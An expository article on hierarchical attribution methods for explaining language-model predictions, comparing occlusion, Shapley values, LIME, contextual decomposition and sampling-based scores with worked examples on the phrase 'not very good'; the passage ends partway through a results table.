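# Hierarchical attribution for language models: scoring clusters of words to explain a prediction

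## From word scores to scored clusters

Hierarchical attribution explains one prediction of a trained language model by arranging the words of the input into a tree of clusters, with single words at the bottom and the whole text at the top. Each cluster gets an attribution score, a number that measures how strongly the cluster pushed the model towards or away from a given output. A cluster can be any set of words scored as one unit, and a cluster of adjacent words is a span. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced the idea for networks that classify texts and images.

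Hierarchical attribution is a kind of feature attribution, which Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, describe as finding the input features that most strongly affect a model's output. Hierarchical attribution is also local, meaning it explains one decision rather than the model's general behaviour, and post-hoc, meaning it explains the output of a model that has already been trained.

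Feature attribution on text usually gives each word a score, and often that is enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Their word scores showed that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Word scores reveal this problem without a tree of word clusters, but they fall short when the evidence lies in a combination of words, as it does in negation.

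### What the model returns

A text classifier gives a text a raw score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as positive and negative for a film review. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. With only two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so one number, the positive score minus the negative score, is enough to determine them. A difference of 0 means the labels are equally likely, 3 means a probability of about 95% that the review is positive, and −2 means about 12%. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) use this difference to draw the diagrams in *Beyond Word Importance*. With more labels, one can take the output for the predicted label minus the highest output among the others, as Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) do in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*.

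Two kinds of network recur in the early work. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running state. At each step, its "gates" control how much of the old state remains and how much of the new word enters. BERT, built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), learned from unlabelled text to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Adding one output layer and training the model a little further turns it into a classifier.

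BERT's core operation is self-attention, the mechanism on which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) based the whole Transformer architecture. For each position in the text, self-attention computes a weighted sum over all positions, with weights that depend on how well each pair of positions matches. It can therefore combine the first and last words of a sentence in a single step, whereas an LSTM has to carry the first word through every step in between. Both networks are small and old by 2026 standards, but researchers developed most of the method on them.

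Combining words improves accuracy, though by less than one might expect. On sentences from film reviews, Murdoch's LSTM reached 87.2% accuracy, against 83.2% for a logistic regression that ignored word order. The larger version of BERT reached 94.9% on SST-2, the standard two-label set of such sentences. So for most sentences, the individual words are enough to get the label right. A word-level explanation can therefore look fine on many examples and still fail on the sentences that make a network worth using.

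### Three ways to score the words of "not very good"

Model-agnostic methods treat the network as a black box and compute scores by masking words. The experimenter deletes some words or replaces them with a neutral token, then runs the model again on the altered text. In an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), masking "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" moves a sentiment classifier's score from positive to negative.

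BERT's initial training included a special mask token, but Devlin and colleagues point out that this token does not appear when users train the model further for their own task, so a masked sentence is unlike anything in the finished classifier's task training. Chen and colleagues use a padding token instead, which leaves the sentence just as broken. The scores are still genuine outputs of the model, but it is less certain how much its outputs on broken sentences reveal about how it handles whole ones.

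Singh and colleagues illustrated their method with the phrase "not very good". Suppose a sentiment classifier returns the following invented positive-minus-negative scores for this phrase when all but the listed words are masked.

| Words kept | Score |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not very | −1 |
| not good | −2 |
| very good | 3 |
| not very good | −2 |

"Good" is praise, "very" has no effect alone but strengthens "good", and "not" turns the strengthened praise into a complaint. This table contains everything masking can reveal about the model's behaviour on the phrase, and an explanation has to compress it.

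The compression that needs the least computation is leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, which masks one word at a time and records how much the output changes. Masking "not" raises the score from −2 to 3, so "not" gets −5. Masking "very" changes nothing, so "very" gets 0. Masking "good" raises the score to −1, so "good" gets −1. The −1 is correct, since "good" does lower the output in this phrase, but a reader who sees a minus sign on "good" will probably conclude that the model has misunderstood the word. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, show the same effect with "not interesting", where occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score.

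Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied leave-one-out to sentiment classifiers on a large scale. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, so a negative score means that removing the word makes the correct label more likely. The lowest score for their best LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in a negative review that read "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Another word with a negative score was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is high praise. The failures they found included sentiment words whose context reversed their meaning, words in the scope of "should" ("i should be enjoying this"), and words inside a concession. In each case, the surrounding words made the word misleading. Leave-one-out is good at finding such words, but it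 scores each word alone and doesn't show which other words were involved.

The Shapley value uses more of the table. It is the average change in score when a word is added, taken over every order in which the words can be added one at a time to an empty input. Three words have six possible orders. "Not" is added first in two of them, changing the score by −1 each time; after "very" alone in one (−1); after "good" alone in one (−4); and last in two (−5 each). These changes total −17, so their average is −2.83. The same procedure gives 0.17 for "very" and 0.67 for "good". For n words, the average can also be computed over the subsets S that do not contain the word, each weighted by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the share of orders in which exactly the words of S come before it.

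The third method, LIME, comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. It draws many randomly masked copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. LIME also limits how many words can have a coefficient, to keep the explanation readable. For a phrase this short, we can drop the limit and the sampling and fit the linear model to all eight rows of the table with equal weight. This gives scores of −2.75 for "not", 0.25 for "very" and 0.75 for "good", plus a constant of 0.75.

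| Method | not | very | good | very + good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | −5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley value | −2.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | −2.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last column is the sum of the two word scores, before rounding. On its own, "very good" scores 3.

### Why the sum goes wrong

The Shapley calculation is correct, and the gap between 0.83 and 3 comes from averaging. "Good" raises the score by 2, 2 and 3 in the three orders where it arrives before "not", and lowers it by 1 in each of the three orders where it arrives after. The Shapley value of 0.67 is the average of these six effects, which cannot be recovered from it. The linear fit has the same problem. With its constant included, it predicts 1.75 for "very good", where its error is the largest of the eight.

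Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explain why refining the method does not help. They call a method additive if its explanation has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked, and φᵢ is the word's score. LIME has this form, and so do the methods based on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee then prove that only one additive explanation has three properties together. The scores must add up to the model's actual output; an absent word must score zero; and if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its score must not fall. That one explanation is the Shapley value. The theorem is a strong reason to prefer Shapley values to other lists of word scores. It gives no reason to think that a list is the right kind of object, because the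 formula has no place for an effect that belongs to two words jointly.

Choosing different numbers doesn't fix the list. For example, scores of −5, 1 and 2 for "not", "very" and "good" match the model on "good" (2), "very good" (3) and the whole phrase (−2). But they imply −5 for "not" alone and −4 for "not very", while the model gives −1 for both. The same list would also perfectly describe a different model that never combines words and scores "not" at −5 wherever it appears.

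In the real table, the effect of "not" depends on the words around it, and this dependence is the reversal. "Not" lowers the score by 1 when it is alone or next to "very", by 4 next to "good", and by 5 next to "very good". A list with one number per word can give "not" only one effect, so it can reproduce the scores of the praise and the final complaint but cannot show that one became the other. Matching the single-word scores exactly also fails, because it forces the list −1, 0, 2, which gives "very good" a score of 2 instead of 3 and the whole phrase a mildly favourable score of 1.

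Trained networks show the same pattern. In a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite", Murdoch and colleagues found that the word-level methods they tried on an LSTM rated "favorite" as neutral or highly negative, although it is a strongly positive word, in the 93rd percentile of their logistic regression's weights. Their own method scores phrases directly, and it rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The gradient-based and decomposition-based methods they compared it with score only words, so they added up word scores to get phrase scores. The opposite error occurs with "never fails to impress". According to Kang and colleagues, word-level methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", though neither word is positive by itself, and miss the double negative that makes the sentence positive.

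Ribeiro and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They still found that linear explanations worked well for several models, which is easy to believe for tasks like sorting newsgroup posts.

The remedy is to score a cluster from the model's behaviour on that cluster instead of adding up the scores of its words. Jin and colleagues make this non-additivity a requirement for any hierarchical method. In the table above, this only means reading another row, where "very good" scores 3 because the model returns 3 for it.

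Attribution methods for text work at three levels. Word-level attribution gives one score to each word. Phrase-level attribution also scores phrases as units. Hierarchical attribution scores a nested set of clusters, so a reader can follow how the score changes as small clusters join into larger ones. Chen and colleagues compare the three on a review that their classifier marked as negative, "a waste of good performance". LIME, a word-level method, singled out "waste". Contextual decomposition, a phrase-level method from Murdoch and colleagues that splits the network's internal activations, singled out "waste of". Neither result explains how the classifier handled "good", a positive word in a negative review. In Chen and colleagues' hierarchy, the most important cluster was "waste of good", and the levels below it showed that the other words outweighed "good".

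### Too many clusters to show

Once clusters have their own scores, someone has to choose which clusters to look at. A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one, because each word is either in or out. It has only n(n + 1)/2 spans, because a first word and a last word determine each span. A binary tree holds even fewer clusters, 2n − 1. It starts from n single words, and each merger of two clusters creates one new cluster and leaves one fewer to merge, so the tree is complete after n − 1 mergers.

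Murdoch and colleagues report that the film-review sentences in their data have at most 52 words and that the average Yelp review has about 160. The counts for texts of those lengths are as follows.

| Words | Subsets | Spans | Clusters in a binary tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 52 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,378 | 103 |
| 160 | about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 12,880 | 319 |

Scores can be feasible to compute but too numerous to read. Nobody can compute the second column unless the text is short. A computer can easily run a small classifier 1,378 times to fill the third, but no person will study 1,378 scores to understand one prediction about one sentence. Only the tree column grows linearly with the length of the text, and 319 clusters is still a lot to read. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that any user can make sense of a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, and that objection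 also applies to a tree over a long review.

Singh and colleagues set the aim that later work adopted, which is a hierarchy that captures the meaningful interactions between words while showing few enough groups to stay simple. They start from findings in psychology and philosophy that people prefer explanations that are simple but informative. In their view, existing methods were one or the other. Some ignored the interactions between words, while others could score any group of words but left the user to search through the groups by hand. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* that choosing the clusters is the difficult part of the method, since each cluster is scored separately.

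"Not very good" is short enough to try every choice. Three words allow three binary trees, which differ only in the pair that they join first. All three contain the single words and the whole phrase, with the scores −1, 0, 2 and −2. Joining "very" and "good" first adds a cluster with a score of 3:

| Level | Clusters and their scores |
| --- | --- |
| Top | not very good (−2) |
| Middle | not (−1), very good (3) |
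| Bottom | not (−1), very (0), good (2) |

Read from the bottom up, this tree shows "very" strengthening "good" and then "not" overturning the result. Joining "not" and "very" first adds a cluster that scores −1, the same as "not" alone, and the tree never shows "very" strengthening "good". Joining "not" and "good" first adds a cluster that scores −2. This shows "not" reversing "good", which scores 2 alone, but it doesn't show the effect of "very". Every score in all three trees is correct, but the trees differ in what a reader will learn from them, and a sentence of 52 words has too many possible trees to check.

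A tree is a good summary only if interactions build on one another, and Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *ProxySPEX* that they do in real models. They took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, recovered the strongest interactions among the input parts, and removed one part at a time from each. More than 80% of the smaller groups that remained were also among the strongest. This is encouraging, but the average includes single words, which pass almost automatically because removing the word leaves only the empty set. The finding also concerns all the smaller groups inside a larger one, whereas a binary tree has room for only some of them. If three words interact strongly in every pairing, the tree shows only one of the three pairs.

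Designers of hierarchical methods face three choices, one of which is how to build the tree. Singh and colleagues merge single words into larger groups, while Chen and colleagues repeatedly split the whole text. Both allow only spans of adjacent words as clusters, so neither can pair "not" with "good" when other words separate them. Ju and colleagues dropped that restriction.

A method must also define how to measure interaction, which is the joint effect of two clusters minus the sum of their separate effects. Methods usually use the strength of the interaction to choose which clusters to join or where to split. If "very" scores 0, "good" scores 2, and "very good" scores 3, the interaction is 3 − (0 + 2) = 1.

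The remaining choice is how to score a cluster. The table in the example uses the model's output when the cluster stands alone, but leave-one-out extends to clusters just as naturally. Masking "very good" and keeping "not" changes the output from −2 to −1, so leave-one-out gives "very good" a score of −1, which counts as a mild complaint, whereas its standalone score counts as strong praise.

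## Scoring a cluster by splitting the network's activations

To score a cluster by keeping it alone or by leaving it out, the experimenter has to run the model on a broken text. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues designed for LSTMs, keeps the text whole. It splits every activation, meaning every number the network computes on the way to its output, into a part β that comes from the chosen cluster and a remainder γ. The two parts always add up to the true activation:

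h = β + γ

At the input, the vectors for words in the cluster go into β and those for all other words go into γ. Each layer then needs a rule that turns the β and γ it receives into a new pair. The β that reaches the output is the cluster's score.

Many splits satisfy the requirement that the parts add up to the true activation. If the activation is 0, the parts could be 1 and −1, or 1,000 and −1,000. The score's meaning therefore depends on the rules for splitting activations at each layer.

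### The rules for an LSTM

Linear layers are easy to split because W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ, so the weight matrix W can be applied to each part separately. The layer also adds a bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the input. The bias doesn't come from any word, so it stays a separate term for now.

The result then passes through a sigmoid or tanh function, and the output for a sum is not the sum of the outputs. Up to four terms go into each function: one from the current word, one from the cluster's part of the previous state, one from the remainder of that state, and the bias. Murdoch and colleagues add these terms one at a time, record how much each changes the output, and average over the possible orders. For two terms, the share of y₁ is

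½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

This is also a Shapley value, but it is computed over at most four numbers inside one unit instead of all the words in a sentence, so there are at most 24 orders to average over. Scores improved when the bias always came first, which reduces the maximum to six orders.

The gates are where words combine. An LSTM updates its memory c by

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

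where g is the new content, f and i are the gates for old and new content, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose a gate has the value 0.8, of which 0.2 comes from the cluster, 0.5 from other words and 0.1 from the bias. It multiplies new content of −0.2, made up of 0.5 from the cluster and −0.7 from other words. The product is −0.16. Multiplied out, it contains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, where both factors come from the cluster, and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, where one factor is the bias. The cluster gets these two terms, 0.15 in all. Every term with a factor from another word goes to γ, which gets −0.31. A product of two biases would go to γ as well.

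This rule makes the scores non-additive. When the cluster is "good", any product of a "not" term and a "good" term goes to γ, so "good" can keep a positive score inside a negative sentence. When the cluster is "not good", the same product goes to β, so the score for "not good" includes an effect that is in neither word's own score.

The split is an approximation, even though the parts add up exactly. Murdoch and colleagues do not split the LSTM's output gate, because doing so did not improve their results. Other words can therefore still scale the cluster's part through that gate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, a 2020 paper that builds on the method, notes that γ includes both the effect of the other words and their interactions with the cluster. It identifies how credit is divided between the cluster and those interactions as a source of error.

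Murdoch and colleagues tested the scores on film-review sentences in which a phrase making up a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. A good method should give the positive phrases clearly higher scores than the negative ones. They measured this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which ranges from 0 for no separation in the right direction to 1 for complete separation. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, against 0.61 for a gradient method and 0.58 for leave-one-out. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, reached 0.33 and gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. People labelled the phrases, however, so the test is more direct evidence that the scores match human judgment than that they are faithful to the LSTM.

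### New rules for deeper networks

Singh and colleagues wanted the same kind of score for other architectures, including image classifiers. They first extended the LSTM rules directly, but on deep networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this produced noisy heat maps and gave enormous scores to some regions that should have had no influence. They then made two changes and added a rule for max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several activations.

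One change divides the bias b of a linear or convolutional layer in proportion to the size of the two parts:

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

If Wβ is 3, Wγ is −1 and b is 2, the cluster gets three quarters of the bias, so the new β is 4.5 and the new γ is −0.5. Max-pooling selects the unit with the largest true activation, as usual, and keeps that unit's β and γ. A cluster can therefore lose a large β if the unit that carried it isn't selected.

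The other change concerns the ReLU function, which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into 0. The averaging rule of 2018 gives the cluster

β′ = ½[ReLU(β) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(γ)]

while the new rule ignores the remainder:

β′ = ReLU(β)

Under both rules, γ′ is the true output minus the cluster's share. For example, suppose a single unit has no bias, β is 2 and γ is −3, so its input is −1 and its output is 0. Under the averaging rule, the cluster raises the output by 2 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 1, and the remainder gets −1. Under the new rule, the cluster gets 2 and the remainder gets −2.

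| β | γ | True output | Cluster's share, averaging rule | Cluster's share, ReLU(β) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same β, but the averaging rule gives it different shares because the surrounding words differ. Using ReLU(β) as the share removes that dependence at this step. However, ReLU(β) can never be negative, so it can't show that a cluster suppressed a unit. In the last row, the cluster lowers the unit's output from 3 to 1, but its share is 0.

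In a network of linear and ReLU layers with no biases or max-pooling, the new rules give the same β as running the network on the cluster alone with every other input set to zero. The rest of the sentence then has no effect on the score. In real networks, it affects the score through the biases and through which values win the max-pooling. Singh and colleagues compared the two calculations on an image network and found that the results were similar in early layers and diverged in later ones.

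The evidence for the new rules comes mostly from images rather than text. Dividing the bias made the heat maps less noisy, and the ReLU rule removed the enormous scores. The changes made little difference on the small networks for film reviews and handwritten digits.

One score takes about as much computation as one ordinary run of the network, according to both the original work and *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), a later summary that shares two authors with it. Masking takes about the same amount, so the reason to prefer contextual decomposition is that it avoids broken sentences.

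### What is hard in a transformer

The weighted sum that self-attention computes at position i runs over "value" vectors, one for each position j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

The values are easy to split, but the weights αᵢⱼ are not. Each weight starts as the product of a query vector from position i and a key vector from position j, and both can contain a cluster part and a remainder. A softmax then exponentiates these products and divides each result by the total over all positions, so every word in the text affects every weight. Layer normalisation is also hard to split because it divides a vector by its standard deviation, and the standard deviation of β + γ is not the sum of the standard deviations of β and γ.

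Jin and colleagues objected that β depends on the surrounding words under both sets of rules, and found that it agreed only weakly with human ratings on BERT. In their own variant, they did not split the softmax. For clusters below a certain length, they also did not split the divisor in layer normalisation, because they assumed that a few words hardly affect it, and their results improved.

Most later methods also treat the attention weights as constants. This is convenient, but it means that the computation of those weights isn't attributed to any word. If "not" affects the prediction by changing how much attention "good" receives, the changed weight affects the score of "good", but "not" gets no credit for the change.

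How much is lost by freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors depends on the task. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, compared the gradients that reach the input through these weights and divisors with those that reach it by other routes. On SST-2 the average sizes were 0.0006 and 10.35, so freezing seems to lose almost nothing. In English-to-German translation they were 2.26 and 15.05, so the loss is harder to ignore. Gradients also measure the response to tiny changes, so they may miss the effect of a large one, such as adding "not" to a sentence.

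### One part for every word

Yang and colleagues study a version of RoBERTa in which they replaced the usual activation function with ReLU. Once the attention weights and divisors are constants, ReLU is the only nonlinearity left in the model. On a given input, each ReLU unit either passes its value or blocks it, so for that input the network is a linear function of the word vectors and biases, and each word's contribution is its term in the sum.

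*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) applies nearly the same idea to ordinary BERT models. At every position, it carries a separate vector for each input token (a word or piece of a word) through all the layers and the final classifier. It replaces each activation function with a straight line through the origin and the unit's operating point, then multiplies each token's part by the line's slope. For a ReLU unit with parts 2 and −3, the slope is 0, so both parts become 0. With parts −2 and 3, the slope is 1 and both parts stay the same, so the −2 does show up as suppression.

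These word scores do well on AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), the average fall in the predicted class's probability when researchers mask the top-scored words. DecompX reached 0.627 on SST-2, against 0.416 for the best of the four earlier methods in the comparison, which did not include LIME or Shapley values. Leaving out the final classifier worsened its results more than leaving out the feed-forward layers or the biases. Yang and colleagues ran their own version of the test, deleting the top 20% of tokens, and measured a fall of 57.7 percentage points for their method, 53.3 for leave-one-out, 8.9 for the method of Singh and colleagues and 5.7 for random scores. The method of Singh and colleagues failed completely on long film reviews because rounding errors accumulated.

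Contextual decomposition does badly on transformers in this test, but the test ranks single words, and the methods that do best have a serious drawback for building a hierarchy. If every part of a unit's input gets the same slope, a cluster's score is the sum of its words' scores, and a tree built on such scores shows only those sums. Yang and colleagues consider this additivity desirable. They prove that group scores must be additive for a group's contribution to stay the same however the other words are divided. Their best setting departs slightly from strict additivity for numerical stability.

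Contextual decomposition fails that consistency condition. In the ReLU example with parts 2 and −3, the rule ReLU(β) gives the surrounding words −2 when they are the remainder, but 0 when they are the cluster. Jin and colleagues require non-additivity, so the two groups disagree about what a score is for. An additive score is better for dividing the output among the words. To show that "not" reversed "very good", a score has to include the interaction between them, which an additive score has no separate term for.

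### Contextual decomposition returns to the two-way split

*Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2024) keeps the division into β and γ and the averaging rule for ReLU, so its cluster scores remain non-additive. Its method, CD-T, splits the value vectors but not the attention weights. Hsu and colleagues write that splitting the weights is possible, but that the simpler version was reliable enough. A later version also assigns credit through the queries and keys.

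CD-T can also score part of the network instead of a cluster of words. To measure how much one attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel in a layer) affects later ones, Hsu and colleagues put the head's average activation into γ and its deviation from that average into β. They used this to find the heads that matter most in a BERT model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. A set of 30 heads, each at a particular token position, recovered 46.0% of the full model's score for the correct class. The 18 heads found by path patching, which replaces activations and reruns the model, recovered 41.9%, so the larger set may explain some of the difference. CD-T's speed advantage is clearer. It took under two hours for each level of the search, while path patching took more than three and a half.

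The two parts, β and γ, can grow large and cancel each other. When they have opposite signs at some entry, CD-T can set one of them to 0 and give the other the whole sum. This keeps the numbers stable over many layers, but it discards the smaller part's contribution at that entry.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) instead works backwards from the output. It treats both attention heads and feed-forward layers as sets of values, each with a selection score. It assigns credit first to the selected entries, then to the earlier components that built them, in proportion to their contributions. In a feed-forward layer the values are fixed parameters, so all the credit passes through the selection scores. Methods that freeze attention weights leave out this kind of influence.

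### Measurements on larger models

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied decomposition to models with up to 70 billion parameters. It carries any chosen set of parts forward through the network, holding attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed. In feed-forward layers, it divides each neuron's output among the parts using a softmax over how strongly each part matches the neuron.

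On Llama-2-13b, masking the tokens that DePass scored highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by six gradient and attention methods. The tasks were completing facts and working out which of two named people receives an object. When only the top tokens were kept, all the methods performed about equally, with the attention methods slightly ahead.

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues gave models a question together with false information. They trained a linear classifier to recognise untruthful activations, used DePass to trace the classifier's output back to the input tokens, and masked the tokens most responsible. An earlier method, TACS, masks tokens whose own activations look untruthful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CounterFact, a set of factual statements.

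| Model | Question only | With false information | TACS masking | DePass masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |

DePass recovered most of the lost accuracy in all three models. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, TACS did better than DePass with both Qwen2 models.

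These experiments score tokens one at a time, and the softmax rule would need care if it were used to score clusters. Suppose a cluster matches a neuron with strength 2 and the rest of the text matches with strength 0. The cluster gets 88% of the neuron's output, and the rest gets 12% even though it contributes nothing. If the rest is treated as ten separate words, each with strength 0, the cluster's share drops to 42%, although the text and the model are the same.

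## Scoring a cluster by removing it and varying the words around it

Scores that use only the model's outputs need no rules for splitting activations, so they work on any architecture. The most direct one is occlusion, applied to a whole cluster instead of a word:

occlusion(p) = s(x) − s(x without p)

Here x is the text, p is the cluster, and s is the model's score for a label. Researchers still use occlusion on large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes it as a comparison method, where the score can be the log-probability of a generated token.

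The opposite approach keeps the cluster and removes everything else, so the score is s(p). Jin and colleagues call this Direct Feed. On BERT, they compute it by blocking attention to every token except the cluster and the special token the classifier uses for its prediction. Chen and colleagues also score each span in their hierarchies by feeding only that span to the model.

### Where the simple scores mislead

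Occlusion can miss redundant evidence. If a review calls a film "superb" and "moving", and either word is enough to make the model almost certain, masking only one barely changes the probability. Both words get low scores, although masking them together would change the output a lot. Scoring the pair as a cluster solves this, but only if the pair appears in the tree.

Occlusion also gets the interaction between clusters wrong. In the table for "not very good", the classifier returns −1 for "not", 3 for "very good" and −2 for the whole phrase. With these standalone scores, the interaction is −2 − (−1 + 3) = −4, which correctly shows that the phrase is much more negative than the sum of its parts. With occlusion, "not" scores −5 and "very good" scores −1, so the interaction is −2 − (−5 − 1) = +4, which has the wrong sign. Each occlusion score already includes the reversal, so adding the two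 scores counts it twice, and subtracting that sum from the joint effect leaves it with the opposite sign.

Direct Feed gets the sign right in this example, but it depends on how the model behaves on fragments that may look nothing like its training data. To build a case where Direct Feed fails, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual SST-2 data plus isolated words with inverted labels, so that a positive word on its own counted as negative. This network was as accurate as the original LSTM.

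Direct Feed's scores, however, became useless. For single words, their correlation with the weights of a simple linear classifier fell from 0.68 to −0.38. For phrases, their correlation with human sentiment ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.09. The scores accurately reflected the network's outputs on fragments, but those outputs revealed little about how it handled sentences. The test shows that Direct Feed can fail badly, but it doesn't show that such failures are common, because nobody would train a classifier this way in practice.

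### The same score in every sentence

Besides non-additivity, Jin and colleagues require context independence, which means that a cluster gets the same score in every text that contains it:

φ(p, x) = φ(p, x̃)

for any two texts x and x̃ that both contain p.

This requirement addresses the problem with occlusion's +4. To measure what two phrases add by combining, we need to know what each contributes without the other. Jin and colleagues take this idea from game theory, which compares a joint group of players with the two groups on their own. If the score of "very good" already depends on the "not" in front of it, subtracting the separate scores from the joint score no longer isolates the effect of combining them.

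Neither version of contextual decomposition is context independent, because both use the remainder γ, which comes from the other words. The 2018 version uses γ to split activation functions, and the later one uses it to divide the bias. In the earlier bias example, the cluster got 4.5 when the remainder was −1, but it would get only 3.5 if the remainder were −9.

Direct Feed, however, satisfies context independence exactly, because s(p) involves no other words. It is also non-additive on any model that combines words. Direct Feed therefore has both properties, so the case against it depends on a further requirement, that the model should run on something close to a normal sentence.

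### Averaging over other neighbours

Jin and colleagues meet that requirement by giving the cluster many different contexts and averaging its effect over them. They divide the text into the cluster p, a window of neighbouring words whose size N the user chooses, and the rest of the text, r. A language model then supplies replacement words c for the window. The N-context-independent importance of the cluster is

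φ(p, x) = E[s(p, c, r) − s(masked p, c, r)]

where E is the average over the replacements c that the language model considers likely, given p and r. If the window covers the whole sentence, r disappears and the score becomes the average effect of masking p over all sentences that contain it. With a smaller window, the score still depends somewhat on r, so it is only approximately context independent.

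One could estimate the average from real training sentences that contain the cluster, but most long phrases never occur twice. That is why Jin and colleagues use a language model, an LSTM that they trained on the classifier's own training data. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), has four steps:

1. Blank out the words in the window, leaving the cluster and the rest of the text in place.
2. Have the language model fill the window K times, which gives K complete sentences.
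3. Run the classifier on each sentence, then replace the cluster with padding tokens and run it again.
4. Subtract the second output from the first for each sentence and average the K differences.

In this example, the cluster is "very good" in "The acting is not very good here", with a window of one word on each side. The invented scores below are for K = 4.

| Sampled sentence | Score | Score with "very good" masked | Difference |
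| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The acting is also very good throughout | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| The acting is always very good indeed | 3.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| The acting is never very good either | −2.1 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| The acting is really very good too | 3.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

The differences add up to 8, so the SOC score is 2. If the original sentence scores −2 and masking "very good" raises that to −1, occlusion gives the phrase a score of −1. Unlike occlusion, SOC therefore scores "very good" as praise even though it appears in a complaint.

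The score also depends on the language model. If the fourth sample had been another negated sentence with a difference of −0.9, the average would have been 1.05. A larger K reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If the differences with K = 20 varied as much as these four, the average would have a standard error of about 0.4. If the language model overestimates how often "never" comes before "very good", taking more samples won't correct the bias.

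SOC takes more computation than occlusion. Each sample requires two runs of the classifier, so a cluster needs 40 runs when K = 20. A tree for a sentence of 52 words has 103 clusters and would need about 4,000 runs, plus the sampling.

Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) applies the same average inside the network. It runs the classifier on the sampled sentences and records the input h to each activation function σ. The cluster's share of that function's output is the average of σ(h) − σ(h − β), where β is the cluster's part of the input. Suppose β is 2 at a ReLU, and the recorded inputs are −1, 2 and 4. Removing β lowers the output by 0, 2 and 2, so the cluster gets 1.33. SCD treats the multiplications in an LSTM's gates in the same way. It doesn't have to run the classifier on text with the cluster removed, but unlike SOC it needs rules for each architecture.

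### Agreement with human ratings

Jin and colleagues tested both methods on one-layer LSTMs and on BERT. They used SST-2, Yelp reviews, and TACRED, a set of sentences labelled with the relation between two named people, places or organisations. They set N to 10 and K to 20.

Jin and colleagues compared the word scores with the weights of a linear classifier that ignores word order, and the phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings of the phrases in the SST-2 sentences. They did not use these ratings to train the classifiers. The table shows the correlations on SST-2. GradSHAP is an additive method that combines integrated gradients with Shapley values. "Training-set average" is the estimate from real training sentences instead of sampled ones.

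| Method | BERT, phrases | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | LSTM, words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
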